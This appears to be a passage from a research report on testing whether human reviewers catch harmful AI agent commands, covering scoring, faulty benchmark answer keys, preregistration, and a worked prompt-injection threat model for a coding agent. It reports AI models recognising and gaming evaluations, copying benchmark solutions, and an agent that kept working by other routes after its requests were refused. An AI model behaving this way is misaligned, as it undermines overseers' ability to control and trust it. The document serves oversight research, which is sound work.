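Here F₁ and F₂ are the false-alarm rates for suspicious-looking and ordinary sound commands, and w₁ and w₂ are each kind's share of sound commands at work. Suppose developers refuse 40% of the harmless deletions and 2% of other sound commands. In the test, F is 6.2%, over a 5% limit. But if harmless deletions are only 2% of sound commands at work, F there is about 2.8%. The same correction works for H if some kinds of planted failure are more common in the test than in practice.

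Prevalence matters too, because people miss more failures when failures are rare. In the four-week trial, planting 200 destructive commands among the 80,000 real commands raises the prevalence of failures from 0.1% to 0.35%. This increase alone would raise H from 49% to 71% for a rational overseer who has a d′ of 2.12 and considers approving a destructive command 100 times as bad as refusing a sound one.

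Real developers may not adjust this much. To find out, the team can plant commands at two rates in the pilot, though a small pilot will reveal only a large effect. If H rises with the planting rate, the team can correct for this by running a slower trial. Planting 40 commands every four weeks would keep the prevalence at 0.15%, but it would take 20 weeks to plant 200.

### When the answer key is wrong

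Even realistic items produce misleading scores if the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of AI coding, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem didn't specify. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem, so working solutions that used a different name failed.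 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading code, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. In a parallel review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by one individual, put the share of unsolvable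 tasks at 15 to 24%.

Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had nevertheless reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some tests were so weak that they accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

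Answer keys for oversight can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 10% of the commands marked as destructive are harmless, perhaps because a nightly job restores whatever they delete. Developers who refuse 90% of the truly destructive commands and 5% of the harmless ones will have a measured H of 81.5% instead of 90%. If a truly destructive command is marked as sound, careless developers get credit for approving it.

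The best way to verify the answer key is to run every planted command, and a sample of the sound ones, on a copy of the system and record the damage. If a copy wouldn't show the harm, as when a command leaks a private file, two engineers can classify the command independently without seeing the key. The team should drop any command they disagree on. If the best reviewers in the pilot get a command "wrong" more often than the weakest ones do, its label is probably wrong.

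The team should check a random sample of the decisions that the key marks as correct, as well as the commands that developers got wrong. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad work.

The answer key can also leak. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified problems, which means they had seen these in training. Developers can learn the answers from an old incident or from a colleague who has already taken the test. To check for this, testers can keep some planted commands unused until the end of the pilot. A higher H on the older commands than on equally difficult new ones is a sign of a leak. If there is one, testers should replace the exposed commands and use each new one only once per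 team.

### When the AI recognises the test

A live agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might propose fewer bad commands than it would in real use, or write more careful explanations, which would make the reviewers' job unrealistically easy.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers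 did better than its predecessors.

These figures measure how well models recognize tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned tests unprompted in under 5% of cases in every condition. But a model's internal activity can differ between test and real prompts even when the model doesn't mention a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), this difference was large enough to separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

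The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour is less clear. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may help explain the disagreement, since it found only a weak link between recognising a test and acting differently. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, so a team has to check its own agent.

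For claims about honest error, the team can avoid the problem by recording the agent's mistakes during real work and showing them to reviewers later, since nothing the agent recognises afterwards can change a recorded command. Claims about an agent that hides its aims are harder to test, because such an agent has a reason to behave well in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The team could instead have a red team control what the agent proposes. This would show whether reviewers catch hidden sabotage, but not how often the agent would attempt it.

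If the agent has to run live, the pilot can compare how often it proposes bad commands in test sessions and in ordinary ones. The team can also ask the agent to sort transcripts from both, as Li and colleagues did. They recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is as a test alongside its results. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. So if the agent can easily tell the sessions apart, giving it work that somebody would really ask for is likely to help more than adding realistic names and email addresses.

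### Testing people under working conditions

People also change their behaviour in tests, and the test conditions can matter as much as the commands. The team can check most of these conditions in a pilot by comparing the test with the approval log from an ordinary week:

| Condition | Sign of a problem | Check in the pilot | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Participants refuse commands they don't understand | Ask them to explain ten sound commands | Recruit people who do the job |
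| Training | H is still rising when the test ends | Compare the first and last quarters of the session | Add practice, but only as much as real reviewers get |
| Time per command | Reviews take much longer than at work | Compare review times with the log | Give participants a normal workload |
| Session length | Results don't decline, though reviewers say they tire at work | Run a few sessions that last a whole shift | Test over whole shifts |
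| Incentives | Participants refuse far more sound commands than at work | Compare refusal rates with the log | Keep deadlines, and make refusing as slow as it is at work |
| Knowing about the test | Reviews slow down after the announcement | Compare the weeks before and after it | Test rarely, over a long period |

Leaving developers' normal pay and deadlines in place is simpler than designing a bonus. If testers pay a bonus for every bad command caught, participants lose nothing by refusing, so both H and F will rise. Also deducting money for each wrongful refusal is better, but to set the amounts, the company would have to know how developers weigh wrongful refusals against missed bad commands at work.

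Airport security tests screeners during real work through threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener inspects the bag as usual, and the software then reveals that the weapon wasn't real. Testers know the right answer, and the screener still works with the normal queue, noise and fatigue.

An approval screen could work in much the same way. It would occasionally show a planted command in place of the agent's next one and record the developer's decision. It would never run the planted command, even if the developer approved it. It would then tell the developer it was a test and return to the agent's real request.

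The method needs some adaptation because a command belongs to a sequence, whereas an X-ray shows the whole bag at once. A deletion in the middle of a job about fonts will stand out, so the software should insert planted commands only where they fit the work. In the pilot, testers can check whether developers refuse sound commands more often when the software inserted them than when the agent issued them. If they do, they are probably reacting to the interruption.

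Revealing each test also teaches developers what to look for. If H is higher on each developer's later planted commands than on the first, the software can hold back the feedback until the trial ends. Frequent immediate feedback may also lead developers to assume that any alarming command is a test and approve it without much thought.

Developers should know that tests take place, but not when. They also need a promise that managers won't use the results in performance reviews. Without it, developers may refuse anything doubtful to protect themselves. Projected commands can't test recovery from damage or a failure that develops over an hour of conversation with the agent, so both need a full simulation.

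### When language models can stand in for overseers

Human trials are slow and expensive, while a language model acting as the overseer can judge thousands of commands overnight. This makes models useful for testing the scoring, finding ambiguous commands or searching for ways to disguise commands, which a red team can then test on people. None of these uses requires the model to judge commands as a developer would.

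To estimate people's hit rate from a model's decisions, the team must assume that the model and people make similar mistakes, and a similar overall score is weak evidence for that. Suppose developers and a model each catch 80 of 100 planted commands, but the developers miss long commands and the model misses those that depend on company customs. A new screen that shortens long commands might help the developers a lot and leave the model's score unchanged. In the procedural-traces experiment, the language models that judged restaurant recommendations caught almost every error but rejected much of the sound work. Busy developers may well approve nearly all the sound work but miss many errors.

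A model playing the overseer can also recognise that it is being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that test awareness significantly affected models' safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models. A request to approve or refuse a command looks a lot like a test when there is no real project around it, and a model that recognises it as one may refuse more often than it otherwise would.

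To justify using a stand-in, the team should have people and the model judge the same commands under the same conditions, and look for agreement in three respects:

- H and F should be close for each type of failure.
- The model should miss mostly the same commands as people do.
- A change of screen, prevalence or explanation should affect both in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The comparison must use new commands. If a team adjusts the model's instructions until the model matches people on one set of commands, the match may hold only for that set. The result applies only to the version of the model the team tested.

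If a stand-in passes, the team can use it to extend a human trial. Suppose the stand-in refuses 84% of 1,000 planted commands. People also judge a random 100 of these commands and refuse 70% of them, while the stand-in refuses 85% of the same 100. The stand-in's rate is 15 points too high on the shared commands, so the team subtracts 15 points from 84% and estimates that people would refuse 69% of all 1,000.

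This improves on the human data alone only if the model's decisions match people's closely enough. With only the 100 human decisions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 4.6 points. If the model refuses everything that people refuse, plus 15 more commands, the correction reduces the standard error to about 3.8 points. If the model's decisions are unrelated to people's, it rises to about 5.9 points, and the team would do better to use the human data alone. A pilot with 100 shared commands can show roughly which case applies.

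Results from a model standing in for people can't support claims about fatigue, boredom or loss of skill unless the model shows the same declines as people. There is little reason to expect that of software that starts afresh with each command. To support a claim that developers will refuse 90% of destructive commands over four weeks, the team therefore still has to test developers for four weeks.

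## Recording the plan in advance and revising it

By the end of its pilots, a team knows which scoring rule and which mix of commands would make its developers look best. Even an honest team can drift towards those choices once results start to arrive. To guard against this, preregistration requires the team to write down its hypotheses, methods and analysis before it knows the results, and to deposit the document where it gets a date the team cannot change.

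### Preregistration and registered reports

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) describes two habits that psychologists adopted preregistration mainly to prevent. HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) means presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted. P-hacking means letting the data influence decisions about the analysis, often to get a p-value below 0.05. An oversight team would be HARKing if it noticed that developers did better in the mornings and then claimed to have expected this. It would be p-hacking if it dropped two careless developers because their scores kept H below the threshold.

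A registered report adds peer review before data collection. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the current format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts over 300 journals that now offer it. At Stage 1, reviewers judge the question and the plan. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's consent. At Stage 2, the researchers add their results and may include analyses they had not planned. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) found an earlier prototype of the format in a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s.

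Ordinary preregistration includes neither the review nor the promise to publish, but a company can approximate both by asking outside experts to criticise its plan and committing in writing to publish the verdict.

### Evidence from other sciences

Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis tested in each paper was supported in 44% of registered reports, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers.

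This does not prove that registration caused the difference. According to van den Akker and colleagues, the ordinary papers were a random sample of 152 containing the phrase "test the hypothesis", not matched by topic to the registered reports. Researchers may also choose the registered format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Selective publication probably explains part of the gap. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones. If 44% of all psychology studies had positive results and journals published positive and negative studies at those rates, about 62% of published studies would be positive. That is well short of 96%, so either selection is much stronger in psychology, or p-hacking and differences between the hypotheses account for the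 rest.

Two other comparisons found smaller gaps. Positive results made up 64% of preregistered and 79% of other publications in one, and 48% and 66% in the other. Both counted registered reports as preregistered. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports and paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 others from the same year that cited similar literature. They predicted that the preregistered studies would have a lower share of positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

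One explanation is that early review and guaranteed publication produce most of the benefit of registered reports. But larger samples also detect more real effects, which could hide a fall in false positives. This comparison also included only published papers.

Registered reports seem to be better studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports scored much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty. Here too, the difference may arise simply because careful researchers prefer the format.

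An oversight team therefore shouldn't expect a dated file alone to make its results trustworthy. The file does show, however, whether the team chose its 90% threshold before or after it saw the developers' scores.

### What AI evaluators now ask for

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an AI evaluation into six phases. Evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, which they submit to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase. They then collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. Finally, they complete the registration with a report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases, including a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems, but none of these cases tests human overseers.

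On 30 January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models and agents, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft deals only with automated benchmarks, so it is at most a partial guide for a study of overseers. NIST expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

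*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends preregistering evaluation protocols. Auditors would specify the questions, metrics and success criteria before they know the results. The proposal also includes loosely structured red-teaming, because a fixed protocol can miss new kinds of failure.

Few evaluators seem to record their plans in advance yet. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled public information on 635 benchmarks into a common format with a field for a preregistration link, and the field was empty for every benchmark. Some evaluators may have registered a plan without publishing a link that the researchers' software could collect. But about 94% of the results also lacked something much more basic, the model's temperature setting, which controls how random its answers are.

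### What an oversight study should record

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for AI companies that report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks for the exact model version, the conditions that would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the company registered those conditions in advance. An oversight study needs these entries and several more. For the trial of whether an agent's explanations help developers, the record might look like this:

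| Entry | Example | What the team could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model version | Version 1.3, honest errors only | Say after a bad result that it had meant a different source of failure |
| Hypotheses | Explanations raise H by at least 10 points and F by no more than 2 | Present a chance finding as a prediction |
| Comparator | The same screen without explanations | Pick whichever baseline looks worst |
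| Criterion | The results that count as supported, refuted and undecided | Move the threshold |
| Exclusions | Sessions in which explanations failed to load, whatever the developers decided | Remove weak reviewers |
| Model versions | The agent's version, instructions, tools and permissions | Combine results from different agents |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 planted commands, with no analysis before then | Stop on a good day |
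| Analysis code | A script already tested on invented data | Try several analyses and keep the best |

The stopping rule affects the risk of a false positive. A team that runs an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level after collecting each quarter of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 13% chance of finding a difference where none exists.

Publishing the whole record could spoil an oversight study, because developers might learn which commands are planted. The team can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, and release the file after the trial. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the file is unchanged. A team could still deposit ten plans with ten thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so an outside party should keep a list of every plan the team deposits.

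### Pilots and the confirmatory run

The team may change anything in the plan during a pilot, but nothing during the confirmatory run, which decides the verdict. It therefore cannot count pilot data towards the verdict. Suppose it pilots four approval screens with 20 planted commands each, and developers have a true H of 85% on all four. The best screen will show an H of about 93% on average, purely by luck. If the team chose that screen and added its pilot data to the final count, the result would tend to overstate H.

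Carro and colleagues have evaluators register their plan before the pilots and let them adjust the protocol afterwards if they document the changes. They also allow changes to the analysis plan after a first look at the full data. This flexibility may suit exploratory work, but it is too loose for a claim that will justify deploying an agent. It is safer to register twice, once before the pilot and once after. The second version is final, and the team tests it with new commands and preferably with developers who took no part in the pilot.

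If something breaks during the confirmatory run, the team may have to depart from the plan. It should then record the date, the reason and who had already seen any results, and also report the planned analysis if that is still possible.

### A null result and a later estimate

A randomised trial with novices in a biology laboratory is a good model for this kind of reporting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 77 people access to language models and the internet for eight weeks, and gave another 76 access to the internet only. The trial measured how much AI helps people, so only its methods bear on oversight.

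The registered primary outcome was completion of three core tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants (4 of 77) completed them, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the other group, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.759). Hong and colleagues report this null result first. They then pool all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model and label this analysis post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the data. It suggests that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

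The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Because far fewer people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the null result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no effect. The pooled estimate can't settle the question, because its interval includes no effect and the researchers chose the method after the planned analysis was uninformative, but it is a reasonable hypothesis to test in another trial.

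The registered plan also prevented a more tempting mistake, which was to present the most favorable analysis as the main result. On one task, the group with language models did better, but the difference was not significant when the analysis included everyone (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had already chosen the analysis of everyone as the main one, so they reported the second result as supporting evidence. An oversight team will face the same temptation if some of its developers drop out.

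Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial started, but before the analysts learned who was in which group. In that plan, they replaced their original significance test, which is unreliable when successes are rare, with one that works for small numbers. They also lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial had ended, still without knowing the groups.

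Because the researchers didn't know who was in which group, they couldn't use these changes to favour either one. This protection works for comparisons between groups, but it would not work for a claim that developers refuse at least 90% of destructive commands. Researchers could make that claim easier to meet by lowering the threshold, even without knowing which developer is which.

The trial's random allocation is also worth copying. An independent statistician drew it from a public source of random numbers, using times registered in advance, so others can check that nobody arranged the groups. An oversight team could use the same method to decide when each planted command will appear.

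### What to revise after a failed prediction

When a prediction fails, the team should publish the registered verdict before discussing explanations. It should then check the auxiliary assumptions it listed beforehand and ask whether each problem it finds also occurs in ordinary work. If a problem occurs only in the test, the team should change the benchmark. If it also occurs in ordinary work and the threat model omits it, the team has to change the threat model. If the test ran as planned and the threat model described the situation correctly, the claim about the overseers was wrong, and neither the benchmark nor the threat model should change.

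| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| Ten of the "destructive" commands were harmless | Benchmark: correct the answer key |
| Developers recognised planted commands by their style | Benchmark: replace the commands |
| Developers often approve commands on their phones, where the database name is missing | Threat model: correct what the overseer sees |
| The agent makes a kind of mistake that nobody had listed | Threat model: add the mistake, then plant examples of it |
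| Developers saw every command in full and still approved too many bad ones | Neither: restrict the agent or redesign the oversight |
| H was unexpectedly low on Fridays | Neither: register this as a hypothesis for the next run |
| The result falls in the undecided range | Neither: follow the registered rule for collecting more data |

Suppose developers refuse 164 of 200 planted destructive commands, an H of 82%, which refutes a claim of 90%. According to the records, they refused only 36 of the 60 commands they handled on their phones, but 128 of the 140 they saw on a computer. If developers also use their phones at work, the threat model was wrong about what they see, and the claim remains refuted. If the test software sent commands to phones but the real software never does, the error was in the benchmark.

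The team may not announce in either case that developers passed with 91% on computers, because it chose that subgroup after seeing the results. With only 140 commands, an H of 91% would be undecided anyway. If the fault was in the benchmark, the team should report the original verdict together with the fault, and treat the claim as undecided until a new run. If the fault was in the threat model, the team needs a new claim that can also fail, such as that developers will refuse at least 90% of destructive commands once the phone screen names the database.

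Each revision should get a new version number and a note of which earlier results still apply. The next confirmatory run needs fresh commands.

Repeated revisions also give a bad arrangement more chances to pass by luck. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim, three runs have about a 14% chance of doing so at least once. The team should report every run. It can keep the total chance below 5%, however many runs there are, by allowing 2.5% in the first run and halving the allowance with each later run.

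The team should make the same checks after a success, since correcting the answer key only after failures would push H upwards.

### Weak theories, slow exploration and changing models

Registration cannot repair a weak theory. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that reforms such as preregistration are necessary but not sufficient, because a field could fill up with replicable findings that never add to a larger understanding. The same is true of oversight. A company could register the prediction that having reviewers will stop more destructive commands than having none, confirm it, and learn almost nothing. To avoid this, the threat model should explain why overseers will succeed under some conditions and fail under others. Having outsiders review the plan before the trial also helps, because they can reject a trivial prediction while there is still time to replace it.

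Another objection is that registration slows exploration. Writing the plan takes time, and a team that is still learning how its developers work would waste much of that time by fixing every detail. Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered studies did not take longer to get through publication, but that measure excludes the time spent on planning. Planning time is easiest to justify for the run that will support a decision. The team can explore freely before that run and search the data afterwards, provided it labels what it finds as exploratory. Hong and colleagues did this when they broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with language models than without had reached the step, a pattern that the primary outcome alone would not show.

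The hardest objection to answer is that models change before the study ends. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and participants received access to both. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models and cannot show what any single model contributed.

An oversight team can avoid this by keeping the agent's version fixed for the four weeks of its trial, though the result will then be about a version that may soon be out of date. If the team must allow upgrades, it should register a rule for them and record which version proposed each command. Planted commands don't fully protect the result, even though they stay the same, because bad commands become rarer when a new version makes fewer mistakes, which may lower H.

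Results also need an expiry condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certification should name the model version, safety configuration and form of deployment it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when these change materially. As the paper acknowledges, there is no agreed definition of a material change for AI, but a team can set its own condition in advance. For instance, experts could classify a sample of the new version's mistakes, and the old result would lapse if more than one in ten belonged to a class that the benchmark did not cover. The agent would then lose access to production data until a new trial. This check wouldn't detect familiar mistakes that have become harder to spot, so the team should also set a date for repeating the trial even if the condition has not been met. The team can reuse most of the registered plan, so the second trial is quicker to prepare.

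## A complete threat model, worked through with numbers

An imaginary software company wants a coding agent to work on its customers' projects, with an engineer approving or rejecting each consequential action. The company is worried about prompt injection, in which text from an outsider leads the agent to request an action outside its task. The company's numbers are invented, but figures from real studies, each with a named source, help check whether they are believable.

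### What a first draft leaves out

The company's first draft is one sentence:

> Our engineers approve everything important the agent does, so malicious web pages can't hijack it.

Marking the gaps makes it much longer:

The claim "Our engineers approve everything important the agent does, so malicious web pages can't hijack it" is too vague to test. A testable version would specify how many engineers there are, how busy they are, what they see when they approve an action, which actions need approval, and which version of the agent they oversee. It would also specify whether attacks come only from web pages, what the attacker knows, whether "can't" means never or only rarely (and how rarely), and how long the claim is meant to hold.

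The draft also ignores the sound requests that engineers will wrongly reject, and it names no alternative to compare the engineers with. "Hijack" is the wrong event to test because engineers can only stop what the agent asks to do after a text misleads it. They can't prevent the text from misleading it.

### The full version

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the agent, with fixed tools and permissions. It can read files and edit its own project freely, but needs approval to run commands, contact outside services or change anything outside the project |
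| Harm | Private data leaves the company, an outsider gains access, or the agent damages something outside its task |
| Source of failure | Third-party text that the agent reads leads it to request a harmful action outside its task |
| Attacker | Knows how approval works, can place 50 texts a month and revise them, but cannot reach the engineers or the approval software |
| Overseers | 40 engineers, who each handle about five requests per working day |
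| What they see | The task, the exact action, its destination and the contents of any script it would run, but not the agent's explanation |
| What they can do | Approve or reject. The action waits for the decision, and any other route to the same result needs its own approval |
| Volume | 50,000 requests a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
| Tolerated errors | 5 harmful approvals and about 1,000 wrongful rejections a year |
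| Claim | Engineers miss at most 10% of harmful requests and reject at most 2% of sound ones |
| Comparator | An automated checker that decides alone on the same requests |
| Refuting result | A 90% confidence interval that lies entirely above either limit |
| Test | 250 requests per engineer over ten weeks, 5 of them planted |
| Expiry | Any change to the agent, its tools or the approval screen, and in any case after one year |

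The company hides the agent's explanation because a hijacked agent may argue for the harmful action. For the same reason, Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automated checker sees. When Anthropic included both the messages and the results of the agent's tools, the checker did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. But when the explanation is honest, hiding it may deprive engineers of useful information.

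The rule about other routes covers a problem that a developer described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests. After the developer refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

The attacker's budget must also be consistent with the volume of harmful requests. Fifty texts a month is 600 a year, so 50 harmful requests imply that about one text in 12 misleads the agent. The true share depends heavily on the model. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. At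 those rates, 600 texts would produce about 114 harmful requests a year with GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than one with Anthropic's models. Engineers could miss only 4.4% of the 114, whereas the company could tolerate approving every harmful request at the lower rate. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and other attacks could give very different rates, but a company that changes its agent can't keep its old estimate of the volume.

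### Is the required sensitivity plausible?

Of the 50,000 requests, 50 are harmful and 49,950 are sound. Five harmful approvals are 10% of the harmful requests, and 1,000 wrongful rejections are 2% of the sound ones. The engineers therefore need a hit rate (H) of at least 90% and a false-alarm rate (F) of at most 2%, which requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.3 (1.28 + 2.05).

Before building anything, the company can compare this with other people's results. In the study where Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into each session, the 1,053 paid testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The study doesn't report F, but if they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ was about 0.8.

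*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied something closer to this threat model. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those 7 and 5.9% of the rest, for a d′ of about 1.8. They especially often missed an action that looked helpful, with 30 of them letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight when nobody had asked for a call. Excluding that call raises d′ only to about 2.0.

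| Who decides | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's engineers, as required | 90% | 2% | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.8 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's automated checker, on overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 |

The company's engineers have some advantages over Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and the testers were not working on their own code. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Five requests a day should be much less tiring.

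*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. The most common type was access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36%), which an attacker who wants private data would probably need.

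The best evidence in the engineers' favour is that people notice when a request doesn't fit the task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% of practitioners said they are less likely to grant such a request. These are self-reports, though, and 33.6% also said they have become less careful over time.

A d′ of 3.3 is therefore unlikely unless a pilot shows something close to it. If the pilot gives a d′ of 2, engineers who reject only 2% of sound requests will approve about 26 harmful ones a year. To approve only five, they would have to reject almost 12,000 sound ones. In that case, the company should change the arrangement before paying for a full trial.

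### Designing the test

If the pilot is encouraging, each of the 40 engineers handles 250 requests in the full trial, five a day for ten weeks. Of these 10,000 requests, 200 are planted, so each engineer sees one about every two weeks. The software inserts the planted requests into real work, as threat image projection does at airports, but engineers get no feedback until the trial ends.

Three red-teamers write the planted requests, 50 in each of four classes: sending data out, granting access, damaging things outside the project, and installing outside software. They know what the screen shows and can learn from the pilot which requests got past the engineers, as a real attacker would from earlier attempts. They may not change the requests once the trial starts. Fifty requests are too few to judge each class separately, because five misses in 50 would be compatible with a true miss rate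 anywhere from 5% to 19%.

Two independent engineers check that each planted request is harmful. They also examine every ordinary request that a participant rejects, because about ten of the 9,800 ordinary requests are probably harmful too, and rejecting those is correct. A random sample of approved requests shows whether the estimate that 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests is harmful is roughly right.

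With an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the 200 decisions on planted requests provide about as much information as 143 independent ones (200 / 1.4). *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they give agents. If ρ for misses were that high, the 200 decisions would be equivalent to only about 95 independent ones.

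The company uses Wilson score intervals, a standard method for proportions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can recognise an AI in conversation, also uses them for hit and false-alarm rates. With 143 effective trials and a 5% risk of error in each direction, up to 11 misses in 200 support the claim about misses, and 29 or more refute it.

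The decisions on 9,800 ordinary requests come from only 40 people, so at the same ρ they provide about as much information as 386 independent decisions. Up to 81 wrongful rejections (0.8%) would therefore support the claim that the rate is within the 2% limit, and 311 or more (3.2%) would refute it. The pilot should estimate ρ separately for wrongful rejections, because at a ρ of 0.276, even 8 of them would leave the claim undecided.

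The test is hard to pass. Engineers with a true miss rate of 5% and a true F of 1% are well within both limits, but the test would support the full claim only about a quarter of the time. Giving each engineer more requests would barely help test the limit on F, so if the company can't recruit more engineers, it should expect "undecided" to be the most likely verdict even for good engineers.

### From 2% prevalence to 0.1%

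About 2% of the requests in the trial are harmful, compared with 0.1% in normal use. Many tests are much further from normal use. Bad actions made up 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment and about 34% in the browser game described in Wauters (2026), *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a phishing study, used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

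The remaining gap matters because H and F both tend to fall as bad actions become rarer. If a rational overseer has exactly the required H of 90% and F of 2% in the trial, the optimal-criterion formula predicts an H of 65% and an F of 0.16% at work. The company would then approve about 18 harmful requests a year instead of five.

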